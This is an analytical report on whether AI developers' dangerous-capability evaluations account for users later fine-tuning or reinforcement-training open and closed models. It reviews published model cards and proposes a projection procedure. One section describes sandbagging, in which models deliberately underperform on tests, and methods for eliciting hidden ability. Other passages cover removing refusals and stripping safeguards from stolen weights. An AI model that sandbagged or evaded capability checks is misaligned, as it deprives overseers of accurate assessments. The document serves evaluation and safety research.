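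| Google DeepMind | Indirectly, through systems others are likely to build | Augmentations | Not specified | A new model, or a materially better version |
| Meta | Indirectly, through the planned form of release | Tools and scaffolding | A particular threat actor | A planned release |
| EU code | Yes, through attackers' abilities and safety margins | Fine-tuning and post-training | Realistic attackers | A material change in capability, plus a check every six months for the most capable models |

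The word "fine-tuning" leaves evaluators a lot of freedom. It covers training a model to stop refusing, one pass of supervised training on a few hundred solutions, and a million-dollar reinforcement run with practice networks. Any of these would satisfy OpenAI's instruction for open-weight models, but they could give very different values of *g*, and an evaluator with a release date to meet will be tempted to choose the cheapest.

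The word "realistic" is just as flexible. An assumption about attackers can become wrong without any change to the model, as coding agents and hosted services reduce the need for engineers. The frameworks mostly call for new assessments when the developer's own models change, but OpenAI also promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed, which could cover a cheaper training service or a better public recipe.

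Rules that depend on a "material" change in capability also work only if somebody notices the change. A hosted service could test its customers' models but generally has no duty to do so. If someone trains downloaded weights privately, the developer will probably learn of the change only if that person publishes the model or uses it in an attack.

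## What published model assessments did

Developers publish the results of their release tests in a model card or system card. How well these results support a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability depends on what the evaluators did to the model before testing it. They may test the model as released or a helpful-only variant. Or they may first train the model in the risk area, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples such as worked solutions to hacking exercises, or reinforcement learning.

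Recent inability findings mostly rest on helpful-only variants. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the clearest published case of reinforcement training in the risk area.

When a developer publishes nothing about a test, readers can't tell whether the developer skipped it or ran it without reporting the results. OpenAI's gpt-oss card shows how to avoid this ambiguity. Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The card gives a reason for rejecting each of the other three, which readers can judge for themselves. For example, one recommendation was to have the model make several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best one. OpenAI replied that it had partly tested this elsewhere and expected to gain little from doing it in every evaluation.

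### Open-weight models in 2025

Casper and colleagues checked how often developers of open-weight models report tampering tests, in which the evaluator alters a model, for instance by fine-tuning it, and then measures what it can do. In October 2025 they took ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, chose the most downloaded model family that each had released that year, and read the technical reports.

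Only OpenAI reported any. The other nine families were Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano, IBM's Granite 3.3, Microsoft's Phi-4, LG's EXAONE-Deep, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and the research model LLaDA-8B.

Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may have run tests it didn't mention. They add that good methods may not exist yet, which is partly true. Evaluators have no agreed way to measure the size of an attack. They may count tokens, training steps, computing power or effort, so published tests can be hard to compare.

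Six of the ten developers reported selecting training data with safety in mind. Doing so could lower a model's measured score *s*, but a developer would have to train the finished model further to find out how easily a user could restore the missing ability.

The survey is over a year old and predates DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen3.5, so it doesn't show how their developers tested them. Mistral and Moonshot weren't among the ten organisations it covered.

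### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Inkling is a particularly useful case because its developer, Thinking Machines, also sells reinforcement training for it. The company released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July, under a licence that lets anyone modify them. It tested both models in three ways.

The internal tests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. They measured both what the models knew and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. Other internal tests checked how the models handled harmful requests, including ones that involved tools, images or audio.

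Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. FAR.AI tried to elicit dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users. FAR.AI's work is the most relevant to a claim that the model lacks weapons or hacking capabilities.

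In the third part, Thinking Machines tested variants trained to comply with harmful requests. They performed about as well as other open-weight models. The company calls this training adversarial fine-tuning and meant it "to elicit worst-case capabilities". Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) both describe the variants as "refusal-suppressed variants intended to estimate latent capability".

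This test cannot measure every ability that the word "latent" covers, because a low success rate can hide an ability just as a refusal can. Suppose a model attempts half of a set of hacking exercises, refuses the rest, and solves 4% of those it attempts, for an overall score of 2%. Training it to comply would raise the score to about 4%. Reinforcement training on similar exercises might then raise it to 25% by making the rare successes more common, and the company's test would miss this larger gain.

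The company's account and the two cards report no reinforcement training on hazardous tasks, and they don't give the method, number of examples or budget for the compliance training. OpenAI did publish its method for removing refusals from gpt-oss, which used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Reinforcement training can therefore produce a helpful-only variant without teaching the model anything about biology or hacking, so an evaluator who reports using reinforcement training also needs to report what was rewarded.

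The table uses "not done" where the developer has said it didn't do the training, and "not reported" where its published account doesn't mention any.

| Model and risk area | Strongest variant tested | Reinforcement training in the risk area | Size of the training | Discussion of later training by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | Trained by reinforcement | Done | Not reported | A way for attackers to add harmful capability |
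| gpt-oss-120b, cybersecurity | Trained by reinforcement, with SFT tried separately | Done | 264 challenges, computing time not reported | As above |
| gpt-oss-120b, AI self-improvement | No extra training in this area | Not done | None | As above |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small, weapons and cyber | Trained to comply | Not reported | Not reported | An intended use, and a way to remove refusals |
| The nine other families from 2025 | Not surveyed | Not reported | Not reported | Not surveyed |

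### Why the omission matters for Inkling

Both Thinking Machines model cards list fine-tuning as an intended use and direct developers to Tinker. They also advise against using the models for medical, legal or safety-critical decisions without "additional fine-tuning", testing and human oversight. If further training can make a model more suitable for medicine, it could also make the model better at virology or finding software flaws.

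The company also knew of a more demanding test. Its account cites OpenAI's gpt-oss study as an example of how fine-tuning can reveal the "true capability ceilings" of models in dangerous areas. Small runs on Tinker are cheap, so cost probably wasn't what kept the company from running such a test. Writing good hazardous tasks would have been harder, but the company already had tests in those areas and an outside team working on them.

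Users don't need Tinker either. In a compressed format, Inkling-Small runs on two H200 chips or a single newer B300. The full-precision version needs eight H200s or four B300s. Adapter training needs little more hardware, so a small team could rent enough.

Thinking Machines also tested the smaller model, Inkling-Small, separately, which was sensible because it outperforms Inkling on some tests. It scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with 77.6% for Inkling, and 89.5% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 87.2%. It also uses 12 billion parameters per token instead of 41 billion, which makes each training step cheaper. A developer that tested only its largest model could miss the one that gives an attacker the most capability per dollar.

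### The comparison with other open models

The company's best defence is that it claimed only that the release added little to the risk from other downloadable models, which is a narrower claim than saying Inkling lacks dangerous capabilities. It considered whether users' ability to customise Inkling changed this, but did not report measuring how much customisation could increase those capabilities.

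For the comparison to hold after users have trained both Inkling and a rival, the trained Inkling must not overtake the trained rival:

$$s_{Inkling} + g_{Inkling} \le s_{rival} + g_{rival}$$

Inkling can therefore gain more than the rival from training, as long as the difference is no larger than the rival's original lead.

General benchmarks in the Inkling card give a rough idea of GLM 5.2's lead over Inkling. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, GLM 5.2 scored 82.7% and Inkling 63.8%. To catch up, Inkling would have to gain about 19 points more from training than GLM 5.2. That seems unlikely, so the company's conclusion probably holds for computer work.

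The margin is much smaller in science. On the graduate-level test, Kimi K2.6 scored 91.1% and Inkling 87.2%, a lead of 3.9 points. On a test of factual knowledge, DeepSeek V4 Pro led by 13 points (57.0% to 43.9%). None of these benchmarks measures dangerous ability, but the scores suggest that the comparison needs more evidence in biology than in cybersecurity.

As with gpt-oss, the comparison does not establish whether any of these models could cross an absolute danger threshold. Thinking Machines acknowledges that not advancing the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient". It expects to change its approach as its models improve, and plans to publish a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping.

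The decision to release Inkling looks reasonable for a model well behind the frontier, but the July tests can't justify releasing a successor such as Inkling 2 Small, which learned faster in the company's own comparison.

### Closed models that have passed a threshold

Developers of some leading closed models no longer claim that the models lack certain dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a Critical rating for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore can't defend the release by arguing that the model lacks this capability, and depends on safeguards instead.

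EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) lists the ratings for OpenAI's two November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Once a model's score crosses a threshold, further gains can't change its rating unless they reach a higher threshold, so whether the model lacks the capabilities for those higher thresholds still matters.

| Model and risk area | Rating | Remaining inability claim |
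|---|---|---|
| Astra and Sol, cybersecurity | Critical | None |
| Astra and Sol, biology and chemistry | High | Below Critical |
| Astra, AI self-improvement | High | Below Critical |
| Sol, AI self-improvement | Below High | Below High |

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of biology tests for the High and Critical capability levels. An allowance for later training would matter for the Critical tests.

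*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several newer biology tests that OpenAI calls exploratory. In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops methods for predicting things such as enzyme function, and the evaluators compare its predictions with results it hasn't seen. In Bio-Probe, which is based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis.

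The kinds of tasks in EUREKA-Bench and Bio-Probe would suit reinforcement training, because a model's predictions can be graded against the known results. OpenAI could train a model on tasks like those in EUREKA-Bench and use the original tasks to measure the gain. Bio-Probe has too few results to train on, and could probably detect only a large improvement. Predicting experiments well could make a scientist more productive, but carrying out an attack requires considerably more than that.

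### Anthropic's helpful-only tests

In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that a helpful-only version "remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation" in a test of political influence campaigns. The standard version refused, but this finding of inability doesn't depend on that refusal. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 for the same kind of test.

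This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it covers Opus 5 only as Anthropic trained it. An influence campaign requires planning and computer work, which software can partly check, and persuasion, which only a real audience can confirm. Reinforcement training could therefore probably improve planning and computer work more easily than persuasion. A user able to train the helpful-only version might make rapid progress if it failed because it lost track of a long plan, but progress would be harder to measure and probably slower if its messages convinced nobody.

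Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, show why safeguards and capability need separate tests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. A user may get much less hacking help from Fable, but a claim that the underlying model lacks a dangerous capability must be true of both or neither.

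### If customers can't train the model

A developer of a closed model could reasonably object that testing it with reinforcement training in a risk area is a waste of effort if no customer can do such training. While the model stays closed, testing a helpful-only variant with good tools and many attempts may be enough. If the developer later offers a training service, it can do the missing test first. It can also close the service if customers' models are more capable than expected, although it can't undo any harm already done.

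Theft of the weights is worse because it is irreversible and the developer doesn't choose when it happens. The thief can remove the safeguards and train the model against any grader. If the model is already rated Critical in cybersecurity, the missing safeguards are the immediate problem, because the model is dangerous without further training. In biology, where GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High but not Critical, training could matter more, because a well-funded thief might train the model past a threshold it didn't reach in any test before release.

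The case for skipping this training therefore depends on the developer's security. A company that is confident nobody can steal its weights can reasonably wait until it plans to offer training to users. Otherwise, it needs at least a rough estimate of how much capability a thief could add through training. It could make that estimate after release, since the model's capability at launch doesn't depend on it, but an estimate made after a theft would be too late to prevent anything.

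### OpenAI's tests of o4-mini

Customers could fine-tune o4-mini with reinforcement learning from May 2025, so OpenAI couldn't rely on that objection. The company trained o4-mini as an attacker might before it did the same with gpt-oss. The gpt-oss card mentions those tests but gives no date or scores, so it's unclear whether OpenAI ran them before opening the fine-tuning service or took the results into account.

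The gpt-oss results suggest that the danger was probably small, since gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini on standard tests and customers had far less freedom in training than OpenAI's researchers. But this evidence is indirect, and we can infer little from it about the stronger model that Microsoft later opened to some customers.

### What outside evaluators can test

Outside evaluators usually test whatever version the developer gives them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes unusually good access to several versions of one model that differed only in their safeguards. One had full safeguards, another lacked the classifiers that screen for biological misuse, and an unreleased version had no biological safeguards. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological capability compared with earlier models, but no distinct jump.

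SecureBio's most important finding was that, with the classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with full protection had refused them throughout. This result is useful for an argument based on safeguards, but it doesn't show what someone could train the model to do.

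SecureBio also had only 18 days between receiving access on 26 October and delivering its final report on 13 November. It delivered its first findings on 30 October, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A narrow reinforcement run takes only hours, so 18 days might be enough if the evaluator had prepared the tasks and grader in advance. The evaluator would also need the weights, a training service, or a developer willing to run the training. In 2025, SecureBio tested a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained on biology.

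Other evaluators examine different parts of the safety argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor its reasoning. Those results support arguments from trustworthiness and control. The system card for Mythos 5.2 includes a METR report on the model's capabilities, which the AI blogger Mowshowitz discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). That report is more relevant to arguments from inability, because it concerns what the model can do rather than what it chooses to do.

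Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. An independent laboratory could download Inkling-Small, or train it through Tinker, and measure how much reinforcement fine-tuning raises its score on security exercises. Thinking Machines has invited safety researchers to study the risks of fine-tuning on Tinker and promised grants for work on defences. The researchers would have to keep the trained model private, as OpenAI did with its versions of gpt-oss. Their results would also come only after the original model was available for anyone to download.

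## Allowing for later reinforcement training in an inability claim

A developer can do only a few training runs before release, while users may do thousands afterwards, some with methods that don't exist yet. An evaluator therefore has to estimate *g*, the allowance for later gains, by extrapolating from small runs to larger ones. Casper and colleagues note that the field has no standard procedure for testing modified models, but an evaluator could assemble one from methods that researchers already use.

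### A procedure for estimating the gain

1. Fix the threshold and the adversary before seeing any scores. The adversary needs a budget, a level of skill, and a set of data and tools. METR asked OpenAI to state such assumptions for gpt-oss. It also suggests that developers share concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation, which stops a developer from moving the threshold after seeing the result.
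2. Measure the starting score *s* on a helpful-only variant with good prompts and tools. Then sample each task many times to find which ones the model ever solves. Cai and colleagues sort problems by the number of attempts before the first success: 1, 2 to 8, 9 to 32, 33 to 256, and more than 256. The last two groups show how much the model would have to gain from rare successes or from outside help.
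3. Split the tasks into three sets, one for training, one for deciding when to stop, and one for the final score. Near-copies of a task must stay in the same set.
4. Train at several budgets, each a few times larger than the last. Try more than one grader, and begin some runs with SFT on worked solutions. OpenAI writes in the gpt-oss model card that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".
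5. Fit a curve to the final scores, and project it to the adversary's budget and to its plateau.
6. Add the uncertainty to the projection and compare the total with the threshold.

The sampling in step 2 is expensive if one attempt takes an hour. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, predict pass@k from far fewer attempts. They assume that success rates across the tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which they estimate from the observed successes and failures. The predicted share of tasks solved within *k* attempts is then

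$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\ \beta + k)}{B(\alpha,\ \beta)}$$

where *B* is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. Suppose that a model succeeds on 5% of first attempts. If $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 19, it should solve about 93% of the tasks within 256 attempts. If $\alpha$ = 0.1 and $\beta$ = 1.9, the average is still 5%, but it should solve only about 40%, because a few easy tasks supply most of the successes and the rest are nearly impossible for it.

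Because the hardest tasks determine the result, Kazdan and colleagues also make most of their attempts on those tasks. Using 10,000 attempts in total across a test, they predicted the results of 10,000 attempts at every problem much more accurately than earlier methods did. The method assumes that the model has some chance of solving every task and that attempts are independent. It therefore can't identify a task that the model will never solve, and it doesn't suit an agent that learns from its failed attempts.

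### An invented example

Suppose the threshold on a set of hacking exercises is 60% and the model starts at 35%. The evaluator assumes an adversary with about $1 million, but can spend only $84,000 on three runs. These cost $4,000, $16,000 and $64,000, and raise the score to 42%, 47% and 50%.

The last two gains were 5 points and 3 points, so the second was 0.6 times the first. If every further fourfold increase in budget also adds 0.6 times as much as the one before, the remaining gains are 1.8 points, 1.08 points and so on, which add up to

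$$\frac{3 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.6} = 4.5$$

The plateau is therefore 54.5%. The table compares this with a second projection, in which every fourfold increase keeps adding 3 points.

| Training budget | Score if the gains keep shrinking | Score if each step adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% (measured) | 35% (measured) |
| $4,000 | 42% (measured) | 42% (measured) |
| $16,000 | 47% (measured) | 47% (measured) |
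| $64,000 | 50% (measured) | 50% (measured) |
| $256,000 | 51.8% | 53% |
| $1,024,000 | 52.9% | 56% |
| Unlimited | 54.5% | No plateau |

If the uncertainty is six points, the plateau could be as high as 60.5%, which is above the 60% threshold. The developer therefore hasn't secured its claim, even though the best trained model scored 10 points below the threshold. In terms of *g*, the projected gain is 19.5 points but could be as high as 25.5, which exceeds the margin of 25.

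The plateau is the safer figure to compare with the threshold, even if the developer's adversary has a limited budget. At about $1 million, the first projection gives 52.9%, or 58.9% with the uncertainty added, which is just under the threshold. But the second gives 62%, and three runs are too few to tell which projection is right. A fixed budget will also buy more training as computing gets cheaper, which matters for a model that people can keep training for years.

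Six points is probably too small an allowance for a curve based on so few scores. On a test of 100 tasks, one more success would have raised the largest run's score from 50% to 51%. The last gain would then have been 4 points, the ratio 0.8 and the plateau 67%.

Another run at $256,000 would do little to show which projection is right, since the two differ by only 1.2 points at that budget. The evaluator would do better to enlarge the test first.

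### Where extrapolation fails

Khatri and colleagues had much better data for their plateau curves. They measured the success rate every 100 training steps, using 1,000 held-out problems and 16 attempts at each. They also left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which made the fits more stable. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours predicted the next 8,000 well. They estimated the error in the plateau at about 2 points from three repeats of the same run. An evaluator should likewise record scores throughout each run instead of relying on the final ones.

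Even so, those predictions covered only a doubling of compute, on problems from the same collection as the training set. Cheng and colleagues also used tests unlike the training data. Their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit the curve for mathematics and for the average across tests, but less reliable for programming and planning, which are closer to hacking. The invented example extends the curve sixteenfold, from $64,000 to $1 million, far beyond the range either group tested.

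A sudden jump, like the one on Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles, can also make the projection too low. Their test used a single family of puzzles, so one new skill changed the whole score. Scores on a broader test would usually jump by less, but if 8 of 100 hacking exercises depend on the same missing skill, learning it could add 8 points, which is more than the example allows for. Evaluators can get some warning of a jump by plotting the hardest groups of tasks separately and recording partial progress on them.

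With too few tasks, every score on the curve is imprecise. For a score near 50%, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 6 points requires about 267 tasks, and with 50 tasks the interval is plus or minus 14. Repeating the same 50 tasks averages out the luck in individual attempts, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other tasks. Realistic network attack tasks are expensive to build, so the shortage of tasks may be the hardest problem to fix. OpenAI had only five cyber ranges for gpt-oss.

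Someone may also find a better grader or algorithm after release. The more precise arithmetic in Khatri and colleagues' comparison raised the plateau by 9 points, which would take the example from 54.5% to 63.5%. It made little difference once they had combined it with their other improvements, so the gain from a new method depends on how good the evaluator's own recipe was. Choosing a recipe from small training runs is also risky, because Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that lead with little compute fall behind with more. They also found that longer answers and larger batches slow early progress but raise the plateau.

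Finally, a stronger model may become available as a teacher, and a user may need only a few dozen of its worked solutions, as in Cai and colleagues' experiment. The evaluator can include a run with the best teacher available today, but next year's open-weight models may write solutions that no current model can. A user who trains on those solutions before starting reinforcement training begins from a different model, so the old curve no longer applies.

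### Finding ability the model doesn't show

The starting score can also be too low because the model has an ability that it doesn't show. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created models that did a task well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. They then tested whether training would reveal the hidden ability without the password.

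On tasks with long answers, SFT on a single good example often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. With only a right-or-wrong score to train on, simple reinforcement methods recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining faults in code. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times, for a total of 32,000 answers.

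Reinforcement did worse in mathematics, because the model being trained was imitating a weak model that gave few correct answers to reward. Starting with some mediocre worked examples often led to high scores in fewer steps. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that reinforcement often works but is somewhat less reliable than training on good examples. They also warned that abilities may be harder to recover from ordinary models, because they had trained their own models to do the task well when given the password.

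Later work has mostly confirmed that training on good examples works best. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and found that SFT on matching tasks was the most effective way to reveal what the model could do. It suggests reinforcement training when examples from another model would disrupt a reasoning model's own style, provided the evaluator can judge the answers reliably. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes SFT as the most widely used approach.

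Training the models to comply with harmful requests wasn't enough to elicit their full ability in the auditing study. An inability claim based on a helpful-only variant may be wrong, because a model that no longer refuses may still perform below its ability.

An evaluator may not need to retrain a model to elicit capabilities it is hiding. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) sets a few of the model's internal signals to the values they have when the model answers honestly. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between hidden and honest performance, about the same as fine-tuning. But the right adjustment depends on whether prompting, SFT or reinforcement made the model underperform, and an evaluator may not know which.

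Reinforcement training is most useful where nobody can supply good examples. If a model doesn't explore during training, the resulting estimate of its capabilities can be too low.

Any ability recovered in this way belongs in *s*. In the invented example, the first $4,000 added 7 points, some of which may have been ability the model already had. An evaluator who finds that ability before starting the budget runs gets a higher starting score and a curve that better shows what training adds.

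### Margins and reassessment

A developer can allow for the remaining uncertainty with a fixed safety margin, with reassessment on a schedule, or with reassessment after defined events.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | Simple, and outsiders can check it if the developer publishes the score and threshold | The right size differs between skills and changes over time |
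| Scheduled reassessment | Can catch changes that nobody thought to list | People may use a new method for months before the next test |
| Defined triggers | Leads to a new test soon after a relevant change | Misses private training and unlisted changes |

The model in the example would pass under a fixed margin of 20 points because it starts 25 points below the threshold, but reinforcement training could raise its score by more than 25. The same margin would have been far too large for gpt-oss in cybersecurity if the near-zero gain OpenAI reported was accurate. A margin based on trial training in each risk area makes more sense than one number for all of them.

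Triggers work best when they refer to something the developer can observe. It could promise to test again in any of these cases:

- A stronger open-weight model becomes available as a teacher.
- The developer lets customers train the model.
- Somebody publishes a trained version that scores above the projected curve.
- A new public recipe beats the evaluator's own on a harmless set of tasks.

The developer can check the last trigger with small runs, which take little compute, but these could miss a method that improves slowly at first and levels off at higher performance. The developer should therefore include an occasional large run in its scheduled tests.

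For a closed model, the best arrangement is probably a margin based on trial training, triggers for known risks, and a test every few months for everything else. If a reassessment goes badly, the developer can suspend training by customers, add safeguards or withdraw the model.

A developer can't recall an open-weight model after reassessing it. A new test could still lead the developer to warn people who defend computer systems, or to hold back the next model, but everyone who has downloaded the current one can keep training it. The margin at release must therefore cover later algorithms, graders and teachers as well as the methods the evaluator tried. The model in the invented example doesn't meet that standard, so its developer shouldn't publish the weights based on an inability claim.

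The developer could learn more by releasing the model in stages. Casper and colleagues suggest that a hosted fine-tuning service could be one stage before the weights become public. They point out that the developer would usually not want to restrict the training data at this stage, because it wants to see realistic misuse. A few months of customers' training runs would test far more graders and tasks than an evaluator could invent. The developer could still shut the service down during this time, but it would miss careful attackers, who would wait for the weights.
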